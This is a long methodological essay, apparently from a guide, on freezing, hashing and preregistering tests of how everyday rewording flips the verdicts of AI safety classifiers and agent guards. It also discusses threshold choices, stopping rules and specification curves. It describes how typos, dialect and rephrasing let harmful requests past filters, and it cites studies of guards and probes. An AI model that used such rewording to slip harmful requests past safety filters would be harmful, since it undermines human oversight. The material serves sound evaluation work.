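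Linguistic categories help cover kinds of wording that are rare in the logs. Chataigner and colleagues took three of their five types from a published list of 25 ways to paraphrase a sentence. Such a list is independent of any classifier, but it doesn't include how common each kind is. The catalogue in *perturber* has fifteen word-level edits and three that pad the ends of a text. A plain average over the catalogue would give the word-level edits five times the weight of the padding edits, only because of how its designer divided up the entries. The tester should set the weights separately, before the run.

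Testers can legitimately use the failures of earlier classifiers to choose transformations, since those failures don't depend on the outputs of the classifier being tested. They are a good reason to include dialect, for example. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets in 2019, and all the classifiers flagged African American English at higher rates than standard English. But the new classifier may not fail the same way. A tester who relied on those earlier results and measured only false flags would have missed the harmful dialect requests that OpenAI's service let through.

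Selecting for past failures can also skew the average, as it did in the hard subset of *OR-Bench*. The tester can therefore group the transformations chosen this way and report their flip rate separately from the rate for ordinary users.

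## What has to be frozen, and how others can check it

Ruth wrote her twelve rephrasings before she ran the classifier. If Omar claimed to have done the same, someone with only their two reports couldn't tell which claim was true. Writing the rephrasings first keeps the classifier's verdicts from influencing them, but to convince others of the result, a tester also needs evidence that the rephrasings were written first.

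### Four separate commitments

Freezing means fixing the transformation set and the scoring rules so that later results cannot change them. Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan of the test where others can check it, before the results exist. Withholding means keeping the texts from the classifier's developer until testing is over, and publishing means releasing them so that anyone can rerun the test. A tester can do any one of these without the other three:

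| Only this commitment | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | A company's test team locks its texts in a folder that the classifier's engineers can read, and tells no outsider | The engineers can train on the texts, and outsiders have only the team's word for the date |
| Preregistration | A tester deposits a dated plan to try "twelve paraphrases per text" but writes the paraphrases during the run | Early verdicts can shape the later paraphrases |
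| Withholding | A contractor keeps its texts secret from the developer and rewrites them after every run | The texts drift towards whatever flips the verdict |
| Publishing | Omar posts his twelve texts after the run | Anyone can reproduce his seven flips, but he still chose the texts adaptively |

The contractor's texts are secret, but they aren't a withheld set in the strict sense, because a withheld set is also frozen.

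Of the four, only freezing directly prevents adaptive choice during the test. Preregistration gives outsiders a reason to believe that the freeze happened when the tester says it did. Withholding helps keep a developer from fitting the classifier to the test. Publishing lets other people look for rephrasings that changed the label. A tester can withhold a set first and publish it later.

### What to freeze

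A tester should freeze everything that could affect the flip rate and that someone could change after seeing a verdict.

| Item | What a tester could do after seeing verdicts | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Seed texts | Drop seeds that never flip, or add more like the ones that do | The full list, with labels |
| Transformations | Add variants of whichever one is working | The full list, with the weight of each |
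| Generator | Switch to a model or prompt that writes more disruptive rephrasings | Model version, prompt, sampling settings and random seed |
| Final strings | Regenerate or touch up a text that didn't flip | The exact characters of every text |
| Meaning check | Judge the pairs that flipped more strictly than the rest | The judge, the instructions and the decision on every pair |
| Threshold | Move it to where many scores lie close together | A number, or a rule and the data it uses |
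| Exclusions | Find a fault in inconvenient pairs | The permitted reasons, and what happens to failed calls |
| Main measure | Pick the mean, worst or any-flip rate, whichever suits | One rate, with its direction and denominator |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the rate looks high, or continue until it does | The number of texts and runs |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook because it can bias the result even when every verdict is genuine and every text is properly chosen. Suppose the true flip rate is 10%, and a tester runs one transformation on 100 seeds. If the rate is above 10%, she publishes it. If not, she runs another 300 seeds and publishes the rate for all 400. The rates published after 100 seeds average about 12.8%, and those published after 400 average about 9.5%, so the published rate averages 10.9% across many such tests.

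The classifier has to be frozen too, although its vendor usually controls when it changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. In ten of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A tester who records the classifier's version but not the underlying model's could easily mistake a change like this for an effect of rewording.

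Hardware mattered much less. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only one of the 17 layers they compared, but the share of benign prompts flagged differed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. Recording the hardware is easy, but requiring the same machine is probably unnecessary.

Changing the correct labels or the scoring rules can change a conclusion even if no output changes. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) stored the predictions of two systems that extract relationships from documents and scored them against two official answer keys. They measured how much better each system did on relationships within a sentence than on those spanning several. The first system's gap was 0.031 larger than the second's with the original key, but 0.005 smaller with the revised key, which is statistically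 a tie. They recorded thirteen cases in which a scoring choice reversed a ranking, and in ten of them the choice was how to set the threshold.

### Freezing the strings or the generator

A tester can freeze the rephrased texts or the procedure that writes them. The texts are easier to verify, because everyone who reruns the test sends the classifier exactly the same characters and can detect any change to them. But a fixed list of texts covers only the seeds it was made from, and it loses much of its value once a developer has trained on it.

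A frozen generator can produce rephrasings of new seeds indefinitely. A generator that uses fixed rules is easy to freeze, but a language model is harder because the company that hosts it may update or retire it.

Freezing the generator but not the strings it produces also lets a tester choose among results. Suppose a tester generates ten batches of rephrasings with the same model and prompt, runs them all, and reports the batch with the highest flip rate. If chance differences between batches have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the reported rate will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this, as long as the tester hasn't already tried several seeds.

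Using a mechanical rule can make such a choice look less discretionary. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, tested guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents. To pick examples from a larger data set, they put the number 260828 in front of each example's identifier, scrambled the result with a fixed mathematical function, sorted the outputs, and took the first eight examples in each group. Someone could steer such a rule towards convenient examples only by trying many starting numbers. The number 260828 looks like the date 28 August 2026, so it is the sort of number someone would use without trying any others.

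Freezing both the strings and the generator is safest. The test uses the strings, and anyone who later wants new rephrasings from the same source can use the generator.

### How the threshold rule changes the question

A tester can freeze either a single threshold for the whole test or a rule that resets the threshold for each condition. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how typing errors affect a probe that detects malicious prompts. They made about three small edits to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. The share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. They set separate thresholds for the clean and edited text, so the probe flagged 1% of harmless messages in both conditions.

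The 12-point drop therefore applies to an operator who retunes the threshold for messages full of typos. Most operators would presumably keep the original threshold, and their drop could be different. The edits raised the scores of 5% of harmless messages by at least 0.185, so keeping false flags at 1% probably required a higher threshold. At the original threshold, the probe would probably have missed fewer malicious messages and flagged more harmless ones.

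The measured effect of rephrasing can depend on whether the tester resets the classifier's threshold. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.50 flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, and another 50 score between 0.40 and 0.50. Rewriting the texts informally raises every score by 0.10. If the threshold stays at 0.50, 50 verdicts flip and the false-flag rate rises from 1% to 6%. A tester who resets the threshold to 0.60 to bring the rate back to 1% finds no flips.

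Resetting the threshold after rewording can also create flips. If the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.60, a text that scores 0.55 both before and after rewording is no longer flagged, although the rewording had no effect on its score.

Elsewhere in the paper, David and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 when they test the probe on data sets it hadn't seen in training. They explain that if they tuned the threshold for each data set, the results would reflect both the probe and the tuning. When Shire and Kim kept the old threshold after updating their language models, false flags rose as much as fifteenfold. When they reset it using stored benign prompts, the average false-flag rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

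The natural threshold for a flip test is the one the deployed product uses, applied to both seeds and rephrasings. A tester who also wants to know what retuning the threshold would achieve can register that as a separate question and freeze the texts used for retuning.

### Committing to files with a hash

A tester can prove that a set of texts existed on a certain date without showing the texts to anyone. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. A tiny change to the input alters the whole output. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

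The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the final strings, labels, meaning-check decisions, scoring code and written plan into files. Hash each file and list the hashes in one more file, called a manifest.
2. Add a long line of random characters to the manifest. Without it, someone who guessed the contents of a short plan could hash the guess and see whether it matched.
3. Hash the manifest, and deposit the 64 digits with an independent body that records the date, such as a public registry or a time-stamping service.
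4. Run the test.
5. Release the files. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the deposit.

The files have to keep their exact bytes. A text editor that silently changes the line endings also changes the hash, even though every word looks the same.

The date has to come from someone other than the tester. A version-control repository records a date for each commit (a saved batch of changes), but that date normally comes from the clock on the tester's own computer, and the tester can set it to anything.

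A hash must also be published before the run to show what was fixed in advance. Demirkiran and Ernstberger published SHA-256 hashes of the guards' raw responses but kept the files private. Anyone who later obtains the files can use the hashes to check whether they are the ones behind the paper. But the responses didn't exist until the run, so their hashes are no evidence of what the researchers had fixed beforehand.

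#### What the hash leaves unproved

A dated hash proves that the files existed by that date and have not changed since, but not that nobody had run the classifier earlier. Omar could try a hundred rephrasings in private, keep the twelve that work best, deposit their hash on Monday and run the official test on Tuesday. The hash would still match the files, and his flip rate would be as misleading as before.

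The deposit also doesn't prove that the tester deposited only one plan. A tester could deposit twenty plans, each for a different transformation, run them all, and reveal only the one with the highest rate, leaving the other nineteen as unreadable strings of digits. With the earlier figures of 100 seeds per transformation and a true rate of 10%, the revealed plan would show a rate of about 15.9% on average.

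A registry can make it harder for testers to deposit several plans and reveal only the most favorable one by requiring them to use their names and by listing all their deposits, opened or not. If testers tried the classifier before depositing their plan, the company that hosts it may have a log of what they sent. The most convincing arrangement is to deposit the plan before the version to be tested exists, because nobody can have run it. The testers may still know how the previous version behaved, and some of that knowledge will carry over.

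Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, used a similar order in an unrelated field, testing whether false design notes mislead a language model that writes programs for computer-aided design. Xiao froze the decision rules, thresholds and analysis scripts with SHA-256 hashes in two stages, each before the corresponding data existed, and so could add to the plan later without weakening it.

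Xiao also had to look at some of the data to check whether the sample was large enough to detect an effect. The script for this check had no code for computing the effect's average size or direction, which Xiao confirmed by inspecting the program's structure before running it. A rephrasing tester could use a similar script to check whether any calls had failed, or whether the classifier had flagged enough seeds, without seeing any flips.

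### Frozen, but not preregistered

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study shows why the word "frozen" needs explaining. They selected 64 steps from recordings of AI agents at work, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of four domains. All 64 contained a tag marking text from an outside source. They then fixed the edits, which included rewording the tag, giving the agent's tools meaningless names, and a placebo that changed only the spacing of the data. They sent the steps to a guard only after fixing these edits. Each step went in five versions, three times each, for a total of 960 calls.

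They nevertheless write that "frozen" does not mean preregistered or representative, because they had already inspected the labels and earlier outputs from the guards. They also used those outputs to choose which guard to test. From seven configurations, they picked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 because its decisions on safe steps were the most strongly associated with the tag.

The researchers chose this combination of guard and tag based on the guard's earlier outputs, so any effect of rewording the tag is likely to be larger than it would be for a typical guard. They used the mechanical rule to select the 64 steps, and they fixed the wording of the edits before they knew how the guard would respond. The result therefore fairly shows whether this guard reacts to this tag on these steps, but it doesn't estimate how often guards in general react to such tags.

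After seeing Haiku's results, Demirkiran and Ernstberger decided to test a second guard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same steps and edits. They decided this before looking at any valid result from Luna's run. Adding a guard late does no harm if the researchers report the outcome either way, as they did, but it could otherwise be a way of searching for a better result. Luna still doesn't count as part of the original plan.

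Demirkiran and Ernstberger also released hashes of the set of steps and the prompts. These identify the files, but a hash alone doesn't show when it was made. Their frank account of what they had already seen is more useful than a registration that left it out.

### A prediction and its score in the same commit

Shire and Kim kept a registry of 137 entries, 107 of which stated a prediction. For two of these, rows 12 and 23, the prediction, its score and the results all first appear in the same commit. Both entries say the prediction held. The researchers may well have written the predictions first and saved everything together later, but no one can confirm this from the repository. There is a little more evidence for row 12, because its result file lists an entry committed the day before as its registration.

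A reader should treat both doubtful rows as ordinary findings, not as successful predictions. This slightly lowers the share of predictions that held, from Shire and Kim's count of 69 of 107 (64.5%) to 67 of 105 (63.8%). Neither row supports a claim in the main text.

Shire and Kim explain that "registered" means committed to their own private repository, not filed with a public registry. Claims in the paper rest on 88 registered predictions. For 83 of them, the commit is dated before the recorded time of the run, and for two it isn't. The remaining three have no recorded run time. The training they concern began about a minute after the commit, but the two times come from different machines, whose clocks can easily disagree by a minute.

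The company that hosts a repository keeps its own log of when files arrive, which is better evidence than timestamps from the researchers' computers. Shire and Kim offer this log on request. Depositing the files with a third party would have spared readers from asking and settled the doubt about the three close cases.

The number of failures in the registry may be the best reason to believe it, because someone inventing predictions after the fact would have no obvious reason to include so many wrong ones. Shire and Kim list 24 predictions as failed, five as not supported and three as refuted.

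### What Evaluation Cards ask for

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting AI evaluations. It groups 730 recommendations from 52 papers by stage of evaluation. The design stage includes preregistration, and the stage before execution includes the protocol, scoring, held-out test data, and precautions against contamination and gaming. Most of what a rephrasing tester needs to freeze would fit in this framework.

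The cards are narrower. Reuel and colleagues wanted to fill them in from published material, because researchers have rarely kept up with long forms, so they left decisions made before a run, including commitments to a protocol, to other systems such as preregistration registries. A complete card could describe a rephrasing test well without showing whether the tester chose the texts before or after seeing the classifier's verdicts. To show that, the card would need a link to a dated plan.

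Current reporting falls well short of even the narrower standard. Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce the result. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the format calls for.

### A sample registration

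Here is a registration for an imaginary test of a classifier called Filter 3.2, with 400 seeds and 12 transformations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does everyday rewording change Filter 3.2's verdict on a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests? |
| Classifier | Filter 3.2, with the build number and the version of its underlying model |
| Earlier contact | One tester used Filter 3.1 last year; nobody on the team has run 3.2 |
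| Seed texts | 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, taken from a labelled pool in hash order; list attached |
| Transformations | Twelve, with definitions attached and equal weights |
| Generator | Model version, prompt, sampling settings and random seed attached; up to three drafts of each rephrasing |
| Final strings | All 4,800 rephrasings, in the attached file |
| Meaning check | Two judges who have never used the filter review every pair before the run; both must approve it |
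| Threshold | 0.50 for seeds and rephrasings alike; a score of exactly 0.50 counts as flagged |
| Exclusions | None after the run; if a call fails three times, the report gives the flip rate with that pair counted as a flip and as a non-flip |
| Main measure | Mean flip rate over all 4,800 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Other measures | Flip rate in each direction, worst single transformation, and any-flip rate for twelve attempts |
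| Noise floor | Twelve further runs of every unaltered seed |
| Stopping rule | 10,000 successful or exhausted calls; nobody opens the results until the last one has finished |

The 10,000 calls consist of 400 for the seeds, 4,800 for the rephrasings and 4,800 for the noise floor. Retries after a failed call don't count towards the total.

Every seed needs twelve approved rephrasings, or the any-flip rate would give some seeds more chances to flip than others. If the judges approve 90% of drafts and each rephrasing gets only one draft, 28% of seeds will have a full set. With three drafts per rephrasing, about 99% will, assuming drafts succeed or fail independently. The next seed in hash order with the same label replaces any seed that still lacks a full set. This slightly favors texts that are easy to reword, so the report should give the number of replacements.

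The entry on earlier contact doesn't affect the calculations, but it addresses the main gap in a hash commitment. Researchers who filled it in falsely would be lying, and most are less willing to lie than to leave something out.

The registration should also include the expected margin of error. If the mean flip rate is 10%, the margin will be between 0.8 percentage points, if a seed's twelve pairs flip independently, and 2.9, if they always flip together. To calculate the actual margin, the tester repeatedly draws 400 seeds at random with replacement, keeping each seed's twelve pairs together, and measures how much the mean flip rate varies. Drawing individual pairs would understate the margin, because rephrasings of the same seed tend to flip together.

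#### Reporting deviations

Even a careful plan will probably need changes, so the registration should include a rule for them:

- The testers log every change with its date, the old and new wording, the reason, and which results anyone on the team had seen by then.
- If nobody has seen a verdict, they deposit the amended plan with a new hash and keep the old one.
- If somebody has, the report gives the main measure both as planned and as changed, and the planned version stays the headline figure.
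- They label any analysis that wasn't in the plan as exploratory.

Suppose the run produces 480 flips from 4,800 texts, a rate of 10%. While reading some of the flips, a tester notices that a software fault cut the end off a rephrasing. She searches all 4,800 texts for the same fault, not just the ones that flipped, and finds it in 40, of which 30 flipped. Without those 40, the rate is 450 out of 4,760, or 9.5%. She reports 10% as the planned result and 9.5% as the corrected one. Most readers will prefer the corrected figure, but reporting both lets them see that she made the correction after seeing the results, and how much it changed the rate.

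Shire and Kim report a subtler deviation. They had registered a check that uses a secret stock of harmful prompts to detect tampering with a model. Before the official run, a trial script printed some of the check's results on the tampered models. They had intended to score the check on nine cases, but after the printout they decided to score it on only eight of them, because the registered text mentioned both groups and fitted the smaller one better. The check caught all nine cases, so the change made no difference, and they report both counts. They also withdrew three predictions about another check after seeing in part of the data that its statistic was often undefined. The predictions remain in the registry, marked as withdrawn.

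Lu and colleagues logged 147 amendments to their plan, each with a timestamp. They deposited a snapshot of their files with a permanent identifier and a manifest of SHA-256 hashes. They also mark choices they made after the freeze, including the margin within which they treated two methods as equally good, and they call the finding that rests on that margin exploratory. A plan with 147 amendments is closer to a laboratory diary than to a fixed plan, and few readers will go through it all, but Lu and colleagues supply a sheet that summarizes each amendment in one line. Such a sheet is most useful to someone deciding how far to trust a result if it records whether the researchers had already seen that result when they made the change.

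## Arguments for and against preregistration

Suppose Ruth and Omar test a safety classifier with the same twelve rephrasings, and both report that its output changed on the same seven. Ruth wrote the rephrasings before she ran the classifier, and Omar wrote them after seeing how it behaved. Is Ruth's report better evidence?

Suppose Ruth and Omar each report that a classifier flips its verdict on the same seven of twelve reworded texts. Their reports are equally good evidence about those twelve texts, but not about texts nobody has tested. Say a reader thinks the classifier flips on either 10% or 50% of everyday rewordings. If Ruth drew her texts at random from everyday rewordings, before seeing any results, seven flips out of twelve are about 4,100 times more likely at 50% than at 10%. But if Omar privately tried 200 rewordings, then kept seven that flipped and five that didn't, he would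 almost certainly have found seven flips even at 10%. His report is about equally likely at either rate, so it gives the reader almost no reason to favor one over the other.

The calculation depends on whether the verdicts influenced the choice of texts, not on the date of either set. An early date is only one way to show that they didn't.

### A late set by someone who saw nothing

Ines joins the project in June, three months after her colleagues started running the classifier, and writes twelve rephrasings without seeing or hearing about any of their results. Like Omar, she writes her set after testing has begun, but it is as good evidence as Ruth's because the results could not have influenced it.

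Keeping the writer blind isn't enough if a colleague mentions that slang works well, or if a manager runs several blind sets and publishes the one with the most flips.

A dated deposit lets readers check when Ines's team fixed the transformations, but not what she heard over lunch. The team could instead hire an outside writer who has no account with the vendor, but a deposit is usually cheaper.

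Philosophers of science have long debated the similar question of whether data support a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them than when someone built the theory to fit them, which philosophers call accommodation. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that the early literature commonly drew this distinction by whether the theory or the data came first. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) instead call a prediction novel if it is about an observation that the scientist didn't use in formulating the theory. By that standard, Ines belongs in the same category as Ruth.

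*State of the field*, an article on why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who claims to have predicted data she already had. It quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who compared this kind of lie to fabricating results. If data supported a theory equally well whether they came before or after the prediction, it would be hard to explain why the lie seems so serious.

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A reader who can't see how a scientist arrived at a theory can treat a successful prediction as a sign that she didn't overfit. Registering the transformations for a rephrasing test can give readers similar evidence, but it would add nothing for someone who had watched the researcher develop the test.

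Besides the risk of overfitting, Omar's seven flips may be repeatable and still misrepresent everyday wording. Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test covers both problems. On her account, data support a claim only if the test would probably have turned out worse for the claim had it been false. Omar's results therefore don't support the claim that the classifier often flips on everyday rewordings, because he would have found seven flips even if that were false. They easily meet her standard for the narrower claim that some informal rewordings flip the classifier, since he would have found no flips if there were none.

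### Registering before the model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a procedure to reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Before the model to be used exists, a researcher who wants to label data with a language model registers the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible future models. The researcher then runs the study on the first eligible model released.

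Thomas and colleagues tried it on two tasks with known answers. In one, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, so they counted a prompt and its settings as a successful hack if the model chose the later day in at least 53% of cases. Of 44 such hacks, 32 failed on the next model released. In the other task, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which presumably contained none, and 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model. They then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

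The food-diary result is weaker than it looks, because much of what the procedure blocked may have been selection on noise, which a fresh sample would also have removed. A fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so if all 44 hacks had been pure luck, about 69% would have failed on the next model, close to the 73% that did.

Hacks might carry over more often between models from the same company. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, at least half the hacks still failed to carry over, but some of those groups were very small.

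Waiting for a new model without registering anything isn't enough. On four of the six models released after the registration, at least one of the eleven combinations of prompt and settings worked as a hack, so a researcher free to search could still have found one. The median wait in this study was only about ten days because four companies were releasing models. Someone testing a single vendor's classifier might wait much longer.

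### What there is to register

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, by Michelle Vaccaro, argues for preregistering studies that treat AI systems as experimental subjects. She lists about thirty choices an experimenter can make. Some are easy to miss, such as giving one condition a larger budget of output tokens or deciding which failed responses to retry. Someone testing rephrasings could inflate the flip rate by repeating calls only for the pairs that didn't flip.

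Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter. It tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She created 2,430 versions of one experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed humanlike anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

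Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. Part of the spread may reflect real differences, since one model may anchor more than another, and an anchor may have less effect on a question about a familiar quantity than on one about an obscure quantity. Only the outlier rule is purely a choice about analysis. The other five choices change what the experiment measures, so the 2,430 results are answers to many different questions.

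Vaccaro's registration template covers much the same items as a frozen rephrasing test. It also includes the history of pilot runs: how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct. But the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer, and a reader who knows about the other fourteen can allow for that.

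The template also permits designs that change partway, if the plan includes the rule for changing them. For example, if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%, the researcher switches to harder questions from a reserve list. Similarly, someone testing rephrasings could register a reserve of flagged seeds, to use if the classifier flags too few of the originals to test for flips towards "harmless".

### Four objections

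In 2023, the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro quotes them and replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying versions until one works. Reviews of published research are also cheap to redo, and researchers now widely preregister them.

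She is right about the danger, but tests that are easy to run also help the skeptic. A reader with access to the classifier can write fifty new rephrasings and get an independent estimate within hours, whatever the original tester did. Preregistration matters more when readers can't do this because the classifier is private, the vendor has replaced the tested version, or the harmful seeds are too dangerous to share.

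Another objection is that researchers can game registration by exploring first and then registering whatever worked. Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history. Thomas and colleagues note that registries have some defenses against people who file many plans and reveal only one. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes every plan public after an embargo. Readers still have to trust researchers about private runs made before the first plan.

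Some researchers would accept preregistration for testing hypotheses but see little use for it in estimation. A flip rate is an estimate, so by this reasoning most rephrasing tests would not need preregistration. Vaccaro replies that a plan can specify an estimand or an error measure just as well as it can specify a significance test. Choosing transformations adaptively biases the average flip rate whether or not anyone calculates a *p*-value, which supports her reply.

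The last objection is that registration discourages exploration, and many interesting findings about AI systems were accidents. Registered researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. Omar could register a proper test of the word "die" as a follow-up, though the second study would take time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said that it could add stress and lengthen projects. They also note that AI conferences don't require it. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, which drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

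### Whether registration changes results

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Registration may not explain all of the drop, because medicine changed in other ways over the same decades, and better standard care leaves a new treatment less room to improve on it.

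Vaccaro cites early evidence from psychology that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The difference is largest for Registered Reports, which a journal accepts based on the plan, before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of Registered Reports. The acceptance rule probably explains some of that gap, since a journal can't reject a Registered Report for an uninteresting result.

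Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024), which Vaccaro cites among the favorable studies, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered ones. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, though they tended to have larger samples.

The effect of preregistration may depend partly on how detailed the plan is. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined almost 16,000 test statistics from economics experiments in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* Registration alone made no clear difference, but studies that also had a detailed analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking. This supports registering the rephrased texts themselves, not just their number.

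Researchers also depart from their plans without disclosing it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from a leading psychology journal. Nearly all had deviated from their plans, and only one disclosed every deviation.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a set of preregistered studies of a language model. The plan for its fourth study has a strict rule that any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". A deviation did occur, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. The rule is admirably clear, but it could give less scrupulous researchers a strong reason not to record a small deviation, because they would lose every confirmed result if they did.

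None of this evidence comes from tests of safety classifiers. It supports preregistration when the plan is detailed and somebody compares it with the finished report, but it gives little reason to trust a study just because it has a registration number.

### Running every reasonable version

A researcher can run every reasonable analysis and report them all instead of committing to one. Each combination of choices is called a specification, and a chart of the results ordered from smallest to largest is a specification curve. If the flip rate is about 10% under every defensible threshold, exclusion rule and meaning check, it hardly matters which combination the tester would have preferred.

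Gringras (2026) combined this approach with preregistration in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested whether scaffolds, programs that put a language model's work through extra steps, change the model's scores on safety tests. He gave 2,617 test cases to six models, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, he analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses.

One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points. The effect was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve, which is reassuring because they varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers.

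The multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer, lowered the safe share by 0.8 points in the main analysis. Gringras also ran an exploratory curve of 384 specifications, which varied nine choices and used five of the models. The same scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of those specifications. A reader who relied on the majority of specifications would get the direction of the main result wrong.

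Specifications reuse the same responses, so they aren't independent evidence, and the share that supports a conclusion depends on which options the tester lists. Suppose a classifier's flip rate exceeds 10% at any threshold below 0.40 and stays under 10% at higher ones. A tester who lists thresholds of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 will report a flip rate above 10% in one specification out of three. Another who lists 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50 will report it in three out of four. Neither list looks unreasonable, and both testers reported everything they ran.

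The person who writes the list still has a good deal of control over the conclusion. Thomas and colleagues reject robustness checks as a safeguard against p-hacking because researchers choose which checks to run and report. Vaccaro proposes registering the list and then reporting the result for every item on it. A study that named three models in advance and reports all three is much better evidence than one that tested six and reports the three that worked.

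Even a registered list can leave room for choice. Gringras identified 29 choices in his plan and expected to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications. He ended up with the 18 and the 384, and the choices he varied don't match the 29 one-to-one. He discloses the change and labels the larger curve exploratory. The 74.2% might have been quite different with his original list.

The plan was more useful for deciding how to score refusals. An earlier version of the study detected them by matching word patterns, although Gringras had registered a language model as the judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, and he reports that a keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The current version uses the registered judge. The plan gave a reason to prefer it, because Gringras had chosen it before he knew which findings it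 would favor. A specification curve that included both methods would have revealed the disagreement but given no reason to prefer either method.

He had also registered a margin of 2 points, within which he would treat a scaffold as practically equivalent to no scaffold. The multi-agent effect was −0.8 points, and its 90% confidence interval, from −1.37 to −0.28, falls within that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the same data would not have shown equivalence, so someone free to choose the margin afterwards could have reached either conclusion.

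Registration also preserved a record of his mistakes. He had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but map-reduce cut the score by 19.3 points. A set of questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. He kept it as a control and added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum. In his blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he writes that registration kept him from "quietly rearranging any of this after the fact". This is one researcher's account, but the failed predictions are public.

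For a rephrasing test, a specification curve works best as a supplement to one registered main measure. Every specification on a curve should estimate the same quantity, so mean flip rates and any-flip rates belong on separate curves. The tester can also let the classifier's developer and an outside critic each nominate specifications before the run. If either chooses specifications to favor a particular result, the curve will still include the other's.

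## Publishing, withholding and reusing a frozen set

Suppose the imaginary Filter 3.2 has a flip rate of 10% on its 4,800 frozen rephrasings. The vendor reads the report, retrains the classifier, and asks the testers to run the same texts on the new version, Filter 3.3, which has a flip rate of 4%. The hash still matches the deposit, so nobody has altered the texts, but freezing them can't prevent the vendor from changing the classifier after seeing its scores.

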